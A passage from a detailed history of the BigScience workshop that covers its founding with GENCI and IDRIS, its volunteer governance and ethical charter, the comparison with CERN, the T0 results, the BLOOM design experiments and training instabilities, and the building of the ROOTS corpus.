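# The BigScience workshop: its founding and history, 2021 to 2022

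## Why BigScience was founded and how it obtained a supercomputer

BigScience was a research workshop that ran from the spring of 2021 to the spring of 2022 and built BLOOM, an openly released language model. The AI company Hugging Face started it with two French public bodies: GENCI, which buys the country's national supercomputers and allocates time on them, and IDRIS, the computing centre of the research agency CNRS. More than a thousand people from dozens of countries signed up, most as volunteers. BLOOM came out in July 2022 with 176 billion parameters. At the time, large companies built most models of that size and often kept them private.

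### Language models before BigScience

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word. CNRS's *Release of largest trained open-science multilingual language model ever* compares it to a phone's predictive keyboard. As GENCI explained when BLOOM came out, the model predicts a word during training, and the training program compares that prediction with the word that really follows and adjusts the model's internal numbers. These numbers are called parameters, and a model's size is usually measured by how many it has.

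*BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022), the paper that presents the finished model, describes earlier findings that language models tend to perform better as they grow, sometimes predictably and sometimes in sudden jumps. Researchers had also found that a large enough model could take on a new task from a written instruction and a few examples, with no further training. The best-known case was GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters that the American company OpenAI presented in 2020.

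Training such a model takes many graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do large amounts of arithmetic in parallel. Computing centres measure their use in GPU hours, where one GPU hour is one GPU running for one hour. Most universities could not afford to train such a model. VentureBeat (2022) put the cost of training the largest models at up to millions of dollars, and cited an estimate that just running GPT-3 on a single rented Amazon machine would cost at least $87,000 a year.

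Besides lacking money, academic groups had limited access to GPT-3. OpenAI had licensed its code exclusively to Microsoft, and many groups could not use the model. Those with access could only enter text and read the output. They did not have the weights (the values of the parameters), so they could not look inside the model or retrain it. Without the training data, they could not tell whether a good answer came from something like generalisation or from a memorised passage. OpenAI had also not shared checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, so outsiders could not see when a given ability or bias first appeared.

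There were a few alternatives. The chip maker Nvidia had published code for large models but left the training to others with the necessary hardware. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, had released models. According to Le Scao and colleagues, it was the only non-corporate developer of large language models outside China before BigScience.

Hugging Face was a start-up in Brooklyn, New York, with French and American roots, and researchers knew it mainly for free software. Its Transformers library gave them a common way to load and train dozens of kinds of model. By June 2021 more than 5,000 companies used the library, according to Tunstall (2021), who worked on open-source software at Hugging Face and presented BigScience at a Swiss conference that month. The company's website also hosted models and datasets that other people had made, so the company had an interest in the best models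 being open.

### The founding conversations and the grant application

The project grew out of talks between Thomas Wolf, co-founder and chief science officer of Hugging Face; Stéphane Requena of GENCI; and Pierre-François Lavallée, the director of IDRIS. They discussed how artificial intelligence research could use Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris that IDRIS had installed in 2019. After an extension in 2020, it had nearly 2,700 GPUs and could perform about 28 million billion operations per second. According to *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022), a retrospective on the workshop, the three quickly settled on training a very large language model, with on the order of 100 billion parameters.

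The date they began talking is slightly uncertain. In its online history of the project, BigScience dates the discussions to early 2021, as does Tunstall. Akiki and colleagues date them to "late 2020 and early 2021" and say the project began in January 2021. The first two accounts were written closer to the events, but Wolf, a co-author of the third, was present at the talks. The discussions most likely started around the end of 2020 and became a project in January.

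The French side had its own reasons to be interested. The AI section of Jean Zay came out of the national AI strategy that the French president had announced in 2018, and GENCI's task was to get researchers to use it. GENCI did not charge for computing time. According to its *Annual Report 2021*, both academic and industrial teams could apply, provided that their research was open and that they submitted it for publication at the end of the allocation period. By the end of 2021, two years after the machine went into service, more than thirty start-ups had obtained time on Jean Zay for AI projects. In the same report, Renaud Vedel, the coordinator of the national AI strategy, cited BigScience as a sign of GENCI's "power of attraction in the service of open science".

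It was not unusual for a company to request time on Jean Zay, but this request was unusually large, at five million GPU hours. That is equivalent to running one GPU for about 570 years, or all of Jean Zay's GPUs for about eleven weeks. ActuIA, a French news site on AI, reported the figure as a quarter of the machine's capacity, though it is closer to a fifth of what 2,700 GPUs could provide in a year. The GENCI committee that handled most AI proposals of this kind allocated about ten million GPU hours in all of 2021. When GENCI simplified its procedures at the start of 2022, it set the threshold between small and large requests at 50,000 GPU hours, a hundredth of what BigScience had requested.

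Wolf did not write the application alone. Victor Sanh and Yacine Jernite, research scientists at Hugging Face, joined the discussions early, and so did a good part of the French research community in natural language processing (NLP), the field concerned with getting computers to handle human language. BigScience's *Founding members* names those who took part in the writing. They included:

- the MELODI team at the University of Toulouse, which worked on meaning and discourse;
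- the LinkMedia group at the IRISA laboratory, which wanted machine-written text in order to study how to detect fake news;
- a linguistics laboratory at the University of Paris that had already trained a French version of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, with over a billion parameters;
- researchers in Dijon who used language models to predict the responses of the human brain to speech and text;
- the GdR TAL, a CNRS network that linked French NLP laboratories with one another.

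The founding circle also included start-ups and larger industrial groups. By the spring, ActuIA had named Airbus, the games company Ubisoft, the translation firm Systran and the cloud provider OVH among the contributing organisations. The academic groups on the list had research questions that required a large model whose inner workings they could study, and few of them wanted to compete with OpenAI.

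Hugging Face filed the application in February 2021. According to Akiki and colleagues, it stressed openness, inclusion and responsibility, and requested the means for a wider range of people, especially those outside the richest industrial laboratories in the United States, to define, build and question a model about the size of GPT-3. The planned size later grew. GENCI's report for 2021 gives a range of 100 to 200 billion parameters, and a 2021 VentureBeat article by Jernite, Wolf and five other project members gives "up to 210 billion".

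The application also placed some limits on the project. BigScience told members in *On the collaborative task and the compute facilities usage* that every experiment on Jean Zay had to stay within the scope described in the application. Only named individuals could use the machine. They needed a fixed internet address in France and had to pass a government background check, which could take months and allowed no appeal. Although the project advertised its openness, most of its members would therefore never be able to log in. BigScience's *Organisation* describes a further safeguard, a committee of the public bodies behind the supercomputer that could veto, by a two-thirds majority, decisions about how the project used the machine and what data it put there.

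### The founders' argument

The founders of BigScience explained their reasons in a public statement on its website. They complained that a few technology giants held most of the resources needed to train the best models, and their main objection was that this was bad for research. Closed models left basic questions about their abilities, failures and biases to the companies that sold them. Even companies willing to grant access had not designed their models for research. Akiki and colleagues add that the people these systems were most likely to harm also had no say in them.

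The next argument was that a single shared model would save the electricity used when several companies each train a similar model in private. Tunstall's slides also state that nobody was properly documenting the carbon emissions. I think most readers would agree that the energy argument is the weakest part of the case, since it works only if laboratories use the shared model instead of training their own, and a company that sells access to its model has little reason to do that. In the short run, BigScience added one more large training run to the total.

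The complaint about language is better supported. Most large models were trained mainly on English text. Le Scao and colleagues mention notable exceptions in Chinese and Korean, but speakers of most other languages had few models to choose from. The founders also objected to the training text, which companies had gathered from the web with limited care. It represented some populations badly and contained harmful stereotypes and personal information. The founders thought developers usually addressed such problems after the model was finished, an approach Akiki and colleagues call "train first, ask questions later". They hoped to reverse this order by bringing in linguists, lawyers and social scientists before training began.

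The founders took physics as their model. CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics near Geneva, runs the Large Hadron Collider, an accelerator that thousands of scientists share because no single university could build one. According to Tunstall's slides, the collider has involved more than 10,000 researchers from over 100 countries and led to 59 newly discovered particles of the hadron family and more than 2,800 papers. The slides also mention the International Space Station and the fusion reactor ITER. The founders thought AI researchers could likewise pool their efforts to build a large language model and assemble the text needed to train it, for everyone to use. In early 2021, nobody knew whether several hundred volunteers meeting online could work like a particle physics collaboration.

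Hugging Face also had something to gain from this, and its staff said so openly. "Obviously, competing directly with the behemoths is not really feasible," its new head of research, Douwe Kiela, told VentureBeat in January 2022, and he added that a small company could move fast and work closely with academics. This interest helps explain why a start-up was willing to assign staff to a project whose results it planned to give away, though it doesn't weaken the argument about closed models.

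BigScience planned to produce a multilingual dataset, a language model, the software for making both, and documentation of the whole process. But the founders wrote that the project's success would "ultimately be measured by its long-term impact" on the field, by which they meant its influence on how researchers organise large scientific projects. This test was ambitious but vague, with no threshold or date, and it depended on whether researchers changed how they worked rather than on how well the model, BLOOM, performed.

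### From application to kick-off

Accounts differ on whether BigScience began involving researchers outside France before or after it won the grant of computing time. In the BLOOM paper, Le Scao and colleagues write that the project "started after being awarded" the computing time and then quickly opened up from its French core to the rest of the world. But BigScience's month-by-month chronicle from 2021 places both the application and the first involvement of researchers abroad in February. Tunstall's timeline, presented only seven weeks after the kick-off, puts the international opening straight after the application, and has the project passing 200 participants before GENCI accepted the application on 19 April. These two records are earlier and more exact than the BLOOM paper, which compresses the whole history into a few sentences, so it is very probable that their order is right and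 that the founders recruited some 200 people before they had secured a computer.

Tunstall qualifies the entry for 19 April with the words "first half of the project". GENCI seems to have approved only part of the plan by then, although its annual report lists the full five million hours as granted.

With 200 people involved, the founders needed a structure, and they chose a research workshop. In computer science, a workshop is normally a short meeting attached to a conference, where a few chairs put together a programme and sometimes set a common task for the participants. The founders kept the chairs, the committees and the common task, but extended the meeting to a year. They considered this the most inclusive and flexible form available, and researchers already knew it. People could give it as much time as they had, from reading a newsletter every two weeks to leading a group.

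An informal collaboration was also quick to set up. Creating a legal entity, which could have raised money and hired staff, came up several times during the project, but Akiki and colleagues recall that it would have taken too long. The informal arrangement suited researchers in industry, who could join as individuals without asking their management to sign up to a consortium. Without a legal entity, however, BigScience had no money of its own to pay contributors or buy licences for text.

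The workshop launched on Wednesday 28 April 2021, according to BigScience's page for the event. GENCI wrote in its announcement of BLOOM that Hugging Face initiated the project in "spring 2021". The founders date the year-long effort from May 2021 in their VentureBeat article, and Akiki and colleagues refer to a "May 2021 launch event". The May date probably comes from GENCI's calendar, in which regular allocations of computing time begin each May and November. According to GENCI's *New allocation campaign* (2022), round A12 began in May 2022, so A10, the round in BigScience's allocation number, would have begun in May 2021. The project itself dates from January, and its right to use the supercomputer most likely began at the start of May.

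About 250 researchers from some 100 institutions were involved by the kick-off, when the project became public. The organisers held it online and ran the same two-hour programme twice, at ten in the morning Paris time (late afternoon in Beijing) and at seven in the evening (early afternoon in New York). They streamed both sessions on YouTube and on Tencent Meeting, a Chinese video service. The programme was mostly practical. The organisers introduced the first working groups, each responsible for one part of the project, showed people the tools for joining them, and invited proposals for more. Viewers sent in questions anonymously and voted for those they most wanted answered, and the organisers replied on the project's forum.

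## How more than a thousand researchers joined and organised themselves

### Recruitment and the rules for joining

Apart from Hugging Face, the groups that helped write the application for computing time were French. The organisers wanted the workshop to be more international, so they began looking for people outside their own networks while its goals could still change. According to Akiki and colleagues, they approached mainly grassroots organisations, advocacy groups concerned with equity and the internet, national libraries, and universities with at least one staff member working on NLP. They chose these partners for their location and their knowledge of fields such as sociolinguistics and technology regulation. Most of those they contacted agreed to a video call, and those who could not join were willing to suggest a colleague.

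The organisers hoped to avoid "helicopter research", in which a few institutions develop resources for other people's languages and keep control and ownership for themselves. They therefore wanted variety among the leaders as well as the members, and asked participants what would make it easier for them to chair a group. At events to catalogue sources of text, volunteers could list whatever was useful for their own work, even if BigScience could not train a model on it. VentureBeat reported that the project drew on the expertise of the communities Machine Learning Tokyo, VietAI and Masakhane, a network for research on African languages.

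Ding, Akiki and colleagues (2023) interviewed leaders of BigScience and two other open AI projects for *Towards Openness Beyond Open Access*. They found that prominent members and well-known supporting organisations were important in how people discovered all three projects.

BigScience opened the workshop to researchers in universities and companies who published in peer-reviewed venues as part of their job, and to people whose professional expertise was relevant to the project's social side. On the sign-up page, the organisers said that they would not supply models ready for commercial use, had no mentoring programme, and did not want a forum for general discussions of AI. They directed anyone who wanted to learn about AI to a mailing list for public events.

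The organisers seem to have applied the rules for joining loosely. Ding and colleagues describe the project as open to any interested participant. In a survey at the end of the workshop, participants gave wanting to learn something as one of their main reasons for joining.

Everyone on BigScience's list of participants had filled in an online form and signed a code of conduct. The organisers adapted it from the Contributor Covenant, a standard text for open-source software projects. The code prohibits harassment, personal or political attacks and the publication of private information. Penalties rise from a private written warning, through a period of no contact and a temporary ban, to a permanent ban. Complaints went to the chairs of the working groups, who were also responsible for keeping discussions respectful.

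### What "over a thousand researchers" means

The project had more than 200 participants before it won its computing time, and about 250 at the kick-off in April 2021. Membership doubled over the next three months. On 30 July the NoOverfitting lab, one of the participating groups, reported more than 500 researchers from 45 countries in *Our researchers are excited to be involved in the collaborative BigScience project* (2021), and the organisers gave the same figures in VentureBeat's *NLP needs to be open*. Membership grew more slowly after that. VentureBeat was reporting more than 900 by January 2022, and over 1,200 people eventually registered, according to Le Scao and colleagues.

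Registration gave people access to the project's communication channels and made them "advisors" by default, which, according to BigScience's *Working Groups*, meant little more than reading the newsletter and giving some feedback. Those who wanted to do more added their names to a working group's list. By the end of July 2021, the evaluation group, which chose the tests for the finished model, had eight chairs and 161 members, about a third of everyone involved at the time. But the lists don't reliably show who did the work, and some people appear twice on the same list. The leaders whom Ding and colleagues interviewed said that "lurking", or following meetings and messages without contributing, was common and nothing to be ashamed of.

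After the workshop, Akiki and colleagues traced 365 people who had contributed directly to something the project released, about 30 per cent of those registered. This is a minimum, because the count could have missed people who gave good advice in meetings or worked on something that was never released. Still, given how little registration required, the number of people who did substantial work was probably much closer to 365 than to 1,200. In November 2022 GENCI wrote that the project had brought together over 1,200 researchers. That was correct as a count of registrations, but many readers will have taken it to mean that 1,200 people built a model. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) still describes a collaboration "involving over 1,000 researchers".

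The number of countries is less certain. The reported figure rose from 45 in July 2021 to 50 in the project's ethical charter and 60 in an article by its organisers (Jernite, Ilić and colleagues, 2022, *Social Context of LLMs*). Less than four weeks later, Hugging Face's *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model* (2022) gave "70+" countries and more than 250 institutions. The BLOOM paper that November gave 38 countries.

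Akiki and colleagues counted 38 countries of residence, not origin, among 308 of the contributors they traced. The largest group lived in the United States. Le Scao and colleagues also give 38 but don't make clear whom the figure covers. GENCI then applied it to all 1,200 registered participants, which is almost certainly a mistake.

None of the sources for the higher figures explains its method. Since the figures rose along with the membership, they probably cover everyone who had signed up. The rise from 60 to more than 70 is the most doubtful, because the workshop had already held its closing event in May and both sources give over 1,000 participants.

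### Committees and working groups

Formally, BigScience had the committees of an academic conference, with Thomas Wolf as general chair. BigScience's *Organisation* describes a scientific steering committee of all participants, about 260 people when the document was written. The committee could propose directions and comment on anything, but its advice was not binding. CNRS introduced its researcher Claire Gardent as a member of the steering committee in a July 2022 interview, a title that, by this definition, every participant held.

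The committee of the public bodies behind the Jean Zay supercomputer was responsible for ensuring that the project followed the machine's rules and benefited the researchers who normally used it. The committee could veto the project's use of data and of the machine. An international group of volunteers could choose the text for its model, but French public bodies could keep that text off the only machine available for the main training run.

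The working groups, which together formed the organisation committee, made the everyday decisions. The organisers proposed ten groups for the kick-off, and any participant could suggest another by filling in a template. There were more than 20 groups and subgroups by the summer and 30 by the end. Most worked on part of BLOOM, such as its training text, design or evaluation. Others studied the project's carbon footprint, biomedical and historical texts, or the use of language models to prove mathematical theorems. The organisers encouraged people to join several groups so that information would spread.

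Each group had one or more chairs, who coordinated the work, wrote summaries for everyone else and joined a call with the other chairs every two weeks. According to BigScience, the chairs also had to produce a basic version of the group's task if nobody else was active. BigScience gave the example of the data groups gathering text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. This would have been much the same kind of data collection that BigScience's founders criticised in large companies.

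Chairs usually nominated themselves. Existing chairs had a say in who joined them, and the organisation working group voted when a choice was needed. Wolf in particular could turn down candidates or ask chairs to step down if they were not doing enough work. The organisers warned of "a certain degree of arbitrariness" and wrote that the project's practical success mattered more than individual wishes. People from outside Hugging Face also held leading positions. The organisation group's three chairs were Matthias Gallé of Naver Labs Europe, Angela Fan of Facebook's AI laboratory in Paris, and Suzana Ilić, a programme manager at Hugging Face.

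Most discussions took place on Hugging Face's Slack, a workplace messaging service, where participants had guest accounts and could see the channels of the groups they had joined. The working documents were on a shared Google Drive. By default, anyone could read them, but only members of the relevant group could edit them.

### Deciding by consensus: the ethical charter

BigScience aimed to make decisions by consensus. As Akiki and colleagues describe it, a group moved forward only after it had addressed the concerns of participants who were directly affected by the decision or had relevant expertise. This did not require unanimity or give every registered participant a veto. The organisers prioritised written discussion so that people could take part from any time zone. They still needed live meetings for subtler points, but these were hard to arrange across every continent.

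The best-documented example is the ethical charter, a statement of the project's values. Its drafters expected members to rank values differently, so they adopted the Confucian idea of harmony, which assumes that different parties coexist. They also separated values held for their own sake, such as inclusivity and openness, from those that served as a means to them. Interdisciplinary work, for instance, was a means to inclusivity. Members could later replace a means without reopening the debate about the value it served.

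Drafting alternated between live meetings every two weeks and written comments on Slack and in the document. Akiki and colleagues recall that emotions played a part when people had to define what they cared about, and that getting many members involved took considerable effort. More people joined in once there was a first draft to react to. Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues (2023) report in *Stronger Together* that some participants from the working groups helped make sure the text fitted the technical plans. Experts in applied ethics and law then made a final revision.

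The organisers had members adopt the latest version of the ethical charter through a questionnaire. This reached people who had no time for ethical debates, but left less room to discuss individual points. According to BigScience, members who disagreed with one of the values kept the right to object. By this stage the process was closer to ratifying a text than to reaching a consensus, though it is hard to see how else several hundred volunteers could have agreed on one.

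The timing of the charter was a bigger problem. In January 2022, more than eight months after the kick-off and two months before the final training run, VentureBeat reported that a team was still working on it. The finished charter therefore cannot have guided the project's early decisions, although Le Scao and colleagues write that it helped to guide BigScience's choices "throughout the project", and Pistilli and colleagues argue that a project should discuss its values before development begins. The founders had already made a general commitment to openness, inclusion and responsibility in their application for computing time, and this could have guided the early decisions.

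Pistilli and colleagues acknowledge that a charter like BigScience's is hard to enforce unless its values also appear in a binding document, such as a licence.

### The closing survey

The organisers surveyed participants at the end of the project and received 24 responses. Akiki and colleagues report that the respondents liked the project's openness and described its community as inclusive and multicultural. The respondents thought BigScience had achieved almost all of its goals, though not perfectly. Most had a background in computer science, often combined with another subject such as linguistics or law, and most worked mainly with other computer scientists. The majority were volunteers who received no explicit pay for the work.

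Respondents rated communication within their own groups very highly and communication between groups much lower. Those who joined late found it hard to navigate so many groups and channels. Some disliked the dominance of English. Most wanted a future project to have a bit more steering, the chance to join earlier, and more funding. Almost 70 per cent said they would take part in a follow-up project, and nobody said they would not.

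The 24 survey respondents were about 2 per cent of those registered, and the 70 per cent willing to return were only 16 or 17 people. Even with a random sample of 24, the true share could have been anywhere from about half to more than four fifths. This sample was not random, since people who answer a survey at the end of a year of voluntary work are likely to be those who enjoyed it, and anyone who stopped taking part after a month probably never saw the questions. The praise is therefore weak evidence of what the membership as a whole thought. The complaints deserve more attention because they came from people who otherwise liked the project.

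### Working without a legal entity

BigScience remained an informal collaboration of individuals throughout. This made joining easier for most people in industry. But Akiki and colleagues write that the lack of a formal partner made joining more complicated at companies where the legal department had a strong say in what employees did.

The greater drawback was that the project depended on goodwill, because it had no money to pay anyone. People contributed because they believed in the project or hoped to gain something from it, such as visibility, training, authorship of a paper or a job. Some did find jobs. Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis, who co-chaired the group on law and ethics, was at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation when VentureBeat quoted him in January 2022, and by the time of *Stronger Together* he worked for Hugging Face. But volunteers had other responsibilities, and BigScience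 could not make them put it first when a deadline approached.

The supercomputer was available only for a limited time, and the slow process of reaching consensus did not fit well with the resulting deadlines. Akiki and colleagues say that the founding institutions often solved this problem by assigning their own resources. They name Hugging Face in particular, and think it "far from certain" that the project would otherwise have achieved what it did. Two Hugging Face employees managed the programme, one full-time and one part-time. In her CNRS interview, Gardent said that the company had coordinated the project and done a significant part of the engineering. At least five of the eleven people the BLOOM paper credits with organisation worked at Hugging Face.

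The volunteers were important to the project. Akiki and colleagues admit that a much smaller group could have trained a multilingual model on existing web text, but it would have lacked the lawyers, linguists and speakers of many languages whom the founders wanted to involve. Although BigScience was an open collaboration, it depended on one company's paid staff to finish on time.

### How far the comparison with CERN holds

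The founders presented CERN and its Large Hadron Collider as their model for a shared scientific project, but CERN's documents describe an institution that works very differently from BigScience.

Researchers joined BigScience by filling in an online form. Joining CERN, whose members are states, is more formal. Twelve European states founded CERN under a treaty in 1954, and it has the legal privileges and immunities of an intergovernmental organisation, as Sharma (2022) explains in *Governance of CERN*. Under CERN's *Convention For The Establishment Of A European Organization For Nuclear Research*, a state that wants to join must notify the president of the governing council, who informs the existing members at least three months before the council discusses the request.

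CERN's decision-making also differs most from BigScience's in its council. According to CERN's *Our Governance*, each member state has one vote and sends two delegates, one representing its government and the other its scientists. The council approves the research programme and the budget, usually by simple majority, and appoints a director-general to run the laboratory. Some votes also depend on how much states contribute. For example, the finance committee's recommendation on CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026) required the support of a majority of the states voting and of states providing at least 51 per cent of all contributions.

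BigScience had nothing like this council. Its steering committee could only advise, and the committee for the supercomputer could block certain decisions but did not run the project. Wolf was general chair because he had helped start the workshop, and no governing body had appointed him.

The gap in funding is even wider. France's share of the CERN budget for 2026 is about 13 per cent, or 160 million Swiss francs, which implies that member states together contribute over 1.2 billion francs that year. BigScience had no common budget, but received computing time worth an estimated 3 million euros, according to Hugging Face. CERN can also plan years ahead, which a one-year workshop cannot. In May 2026 its council, by then representing 25 states, asked for preparations for a decision by 2028 on a new accelerator, according to Nikhef's *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028*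 (2026).

BigScience resembled the community of scientists who use CERN more than CERN itself. According to slides from CERN (2017), the laboratory had about 3,200 employed staff and fellows, and some 13,000 associated scientists, engineers and technicians linked to a home institution. Like these associates, most BigScience participants had jobs elsewhere and shared a machine that their employers could not have provided. But CERN has thousands of permanent staff to build and run its accelerator. At BigScience, IDRIS ran the supercomputer, and a few Hugging Face employees did much of the other work that a permanent laboratory would have done.

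By June 2022, Jernite and colleagues were naming EleutherAI and Masakhane as inspirations alongside the collider. BigScience had become much more like these volunteer networks than like the collider.

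## The working year: first results and preparations, May 2021 to February 2022

### The first public events

After the kick-off, the working groups presented their progress at a public event every two to three months. BigScience usually held these alongside an academic conference.

The first event took place on 30 July 2021, together with a workshop on natural language processing run by ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers. BigScience's programme for the day (2021) lists posters and talks, including one by Olivier Grisel, a maintainer of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, on keeping an open-source project useful to its users and contributors over many years.

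The second, on 20 September, accompanied INLG, a conference on software that generates language. BigScience's programme (2021) included speakers from Masakhane, EleutherAI, Stanford University and KLUE, a project to test language models in Korean. Two BigScience groups also gave longer technical talks, one on prompts (the written instructions people give a language model) and the other on the design of the large model.

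### T0, the first major result

The work on prompts led to T0, a model that BigScience released in October 2021. One popular explanation for GPT-3's ability to do new tasks was that web text already contains many of them, such as trivia questions with their answers, so a model learns to do the tasks by learning to predict the text. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) tested whether training a much smaller model directly on many tasks could give it the same ability.

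The team started from existing datasets that researchers use to train and test language software. One type contains pairs of sentences, labelled by whether the first implies the second. The team turned each pair into a question asking whether the second sentence must be true if the first one is, with "yes", "no" or "maybe" as the answer. After an open call, 36 people from 24 institutions in eight countries wrote prompts of this kind, and the organisers encouraged them to vary their style. The collection grew to 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets, or about twelve per dataset.

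The team then further trained a version of T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, on eight kinds of task, including summarising and answering questions. They tested the resulting model, T0, on four other kinds, such as working out which noun a pronoun refers to. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of the 11 test datasets, although GPT-3 was about 16 times larger.

This was an impressive result for 2021, and the team's reporting, if anything, favored GPT-3. The team reported T0's median score over all the prompts for a dataset, while OpenAI had published GPT-3's score for only one prompt. When the team tried ten prompts with GPT-3 on one dataset, nine gave results close to guessing. But the tests were all in English, and many only required choosing between a few given answers. They showed that training on instructions could make up for a much smaller size on tasks like these, but they didn't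 show that T0 was the better model overall.

Google researchers published almost the same method at about the same time, with a model called FLAN. They found that the method made a model with 8 billion parameters worse at new tasks. Sanh and colleagues suggested that T0 might have avoided this because it started from a different type of model and had more varied prompts. Their experiments give some support to the second explanation, since using an average of 5.7 prompts per dataset instead of one improved the median score on 8 of the 11 test datasets. This is one of the few measurable benefits of BigScience's many contributors, although a smaller group writing more prompts each might have done just as well.

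T0, the first major result of a project meant to reduce dependence on large companies, began with a Google model. The team trained all its models on Google's chips, using free credits from Google, and used the French supercomputer Jean Zay only for evaluation and data processing.

The team had excluded datasets with potentially harmful content, but the models could still produce harmful output. On the model's documentation page, BigScience reported that T0++, the version trained on the most data, answered "yes" when asked whether the earth is flat and whether vaccines cause autism. It completed a sentence about a man's job with "architect" and one about a woman's with "nanny". It also gave sexual answers to harmless questions. In a test with pronouns, T0 was right 68 per cent of the time when the correct answer fitted a gender stereotype and 62 per cent when it went against one. The models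 could not handle computer code or languages other than English, and their performance still depended on how the user worded a prompt.

BigScience later used the same kind of training on BLOOM, after the main training run.

### Testing designs on small models

The group responsible for BLOOM's architecture did not have enough computing time to train several very large models and keep the best, so it compared designs on small models, mostly with 1.3 billion parameters (Le Scao, Wang and colleagues, *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?*, 2022). The group trained each model on 112 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and then gave it 27 tests in English, on which guessing would score about 33 per cent.

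One experiment compared ways of giving the model each word's position in a text. A recent method called ALiBi, which reduces the model's attention to words that are further away, scored 43.7 per cent, compared with 41.7 per cent for a more common method. BigScience chose ALiBi for BLOOM.

In another experiment, training a model on 13 languages instead of English alone reduced the average score in English from 41.7 to 38.6 per cent. Larger models handled many languages better. In a separate series of tests, models with under a billion parameters got worse at Malayalam, Odia and Telugu towards the end of training, while the largest, with 6 billion, kept improving in every language.

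Models trained on The Pile, EleutherAI's mixture of web pages, academic papers and other sources, did better than models trained on OSCAR, a filtered collection of web pages. BigScience had trained a 13-billion-parameter model on English text from OSCAR, mainly to test Jean Zay and look for problems with larger models. It scored lower than an OpenAI model that the group believed was half its size, and the group blamed the quality of the training text.

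These results may not fully apply to a model more than a hundred times larger. In the BLOOM paper, Le Scao and colleagues acknowledge later research showing that models behave differently above about 6.7 billion parameters, which casts some doubt on conclusions drawn from smaller ones.

### The trial at 104 billion parameters

The engineers could also learn little from small models about the instabilities that can ruin the training of a large one. They therefore started a trial with 104 billion parameters, which they never intended to finish. It was under way by 24 September 2021, when they were uploading records to BigScience's *tr8-104B-logs* (2021), and the last training curves date from 30 November. Anyone could follow the logs online, and they were updated hourly, according to BigScience's *Research workshop on large language models*.

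The engineers wrote in *Train 8*, their page on the trial, that they expected instabilities above 100 billion parameters and wanted to encounter them while other features of the main model were still in development. They made instabilities more likely by giving the model unusually wide layers, with a width-to-depth ratio of 512 instead of the usual 150 to 200. One copy of the model needed 128 GPUs, compared with eight for the 13-billion-parameter model.

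During training, a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, should gradually fall. In the trial it sometimes rose suddenly. According to the engineers' summary, *Lessons learned*, it occasionally came back down after about 2,000 training steps, but more often it never recovered. At other times the loss rose gradually.

Several changes helped:

- **Smaller starting values.** Training begins with random numbers as the model's parameters, and the software's default range was much too wide for a model of this shape. In *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities*, Bekman and Foreman (2024) recall that the trial could not get past the first few thousand steps until the engineers reduced it.
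- **An extra normalisation layer.** This rescaled the numbers immediately after the model had converted the tokens into numerical form, and it helped a lot with the worst jumps.
- **A lower learning rate.** The engineers halved the size of the adjustments that the model made at each step. This helped, though the loss still jumped once and took about 2,000 steps to recover.
- **Skipping text.** If training went wrong, they could return to the last saved copy and leave out the text that the model had been reading at the time.

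Much of what the team tried did not work, including a different random seed, a slower start to training and a different ratio of width to depth.

A further cause was the number format, FP16, which cannot hold values above about 65,000, so even multiplying 300 by 300 exceeds its limit. The BF16 format takes up the same space and covers a much larger range, but is less precise. The GPUs intended for the main run supported BF16, and in January 2022 Olatunji Ruwase, of Microsoft's DeepSpeed team, wrote the software needed to train BLOOM with it.

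Hugging Face's article *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* later called the months spent on the 104-billion-parameter model "a complete failure". That description fits the model but is too harsh on the trial, which was meant to find such problems before the main run. The trial showed less clearly which remedy mattered most, because BLOOM combined the new BF16 format with smaller starting values and the extra layer. Bekman, who had worked on the training at Hugging Face, considers the starting values crucial, while the article gives most of the credit to BF16.

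The question has some practical importance because the extra layer lowered the average score in the small-scale tests from 43.5 to 42.2 per cent. BigScience kept the layer as a precaution, but Le Scao and colleagues think BF16 may have made it unnecessary.

### Collecting the text

BigScience also had to find text to train BLOOM. From October to December 2021, it held online hackathons of one to six hours, at which volunteers added sources of text to a public catalogue. Masakhane helped with the event on African languages, Machine Learning Tokyo with Asian languages, and the network LatinX in AI with Latin American Spanish. Other events covered Basque and regional varieties of English.

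In *Documenting Geographically and Contextually Diverse Data Sources*, McMillan-Major, Alyafeai and colleagues explain that the volunteers described each source before anyone collected its text. They used an online form to record who owned the source, where its language came from, what licence it had and whether it was likely to contain personal information. They had to assume that it did unless they had a good reason to think otherwise.

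The organisers wanted the catalogue to serve other projects and benefit the communities helping with it, so they accepted sources that BigScience itself could not use. Supporting languages with few resources was among the most common reasons volunteers gave for taking part. About 360 languages outside BigScience's target groups appeared in only one or two entries each.

By 14 December, the catalogue had 192 entries. Only 41 people had contributed, fewer than the organisers had hoped, and a survey of 11 of them suggested that most already belonged to BigScience or a partner organisation. The entries reflected who had contributed, with English and Spanish making up about half of the target languages recorded and fewer entries for Chinese than for Vietnamese. More than a third of the entries had no information about a licence, and volunteers marked only 13 per cent as free of personal information.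 The catalogue was a good list of leads, but a lot of work remained before anyone could train a model on the text.

### From the catalogue to ROOTS

*The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2022) describes the finished collection, called ROOTS, as 1.6 terabytes of text in 59 languages, 13 of which were programming languages.

BigScience had started with eight of the world's most widely spoken languages. It then expanded Swahili to the Niger-Congo family, and Hindi and Urdu to the Indic languages. Any three participants who were fluent in another language could add it if they promised to choose the sources and guide the processing. Fluent speakers also set each language's filters, which removed spam and other text not written by people for people.

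This involved people much more than a typical web collection does, but it did not produce enough text. Le Scao and colleagues write that BigScience took 38 per cent of ROOTS from a newer version of OSCAR, partly because a model of BLOOM's size needed so much data. Computer code made up another 11 per cent, which leaves about half for the sources that participants had chosen. Some of that half also came from the Common Crawl archive, from which participants extracted particular websites.

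Some of the listed languages made up very little of the text. English accounted for 30 per cent and the whole Niger-Congo family for about 0.03 per cent, despite Masakhane's help.

### Too little time to work in sequence

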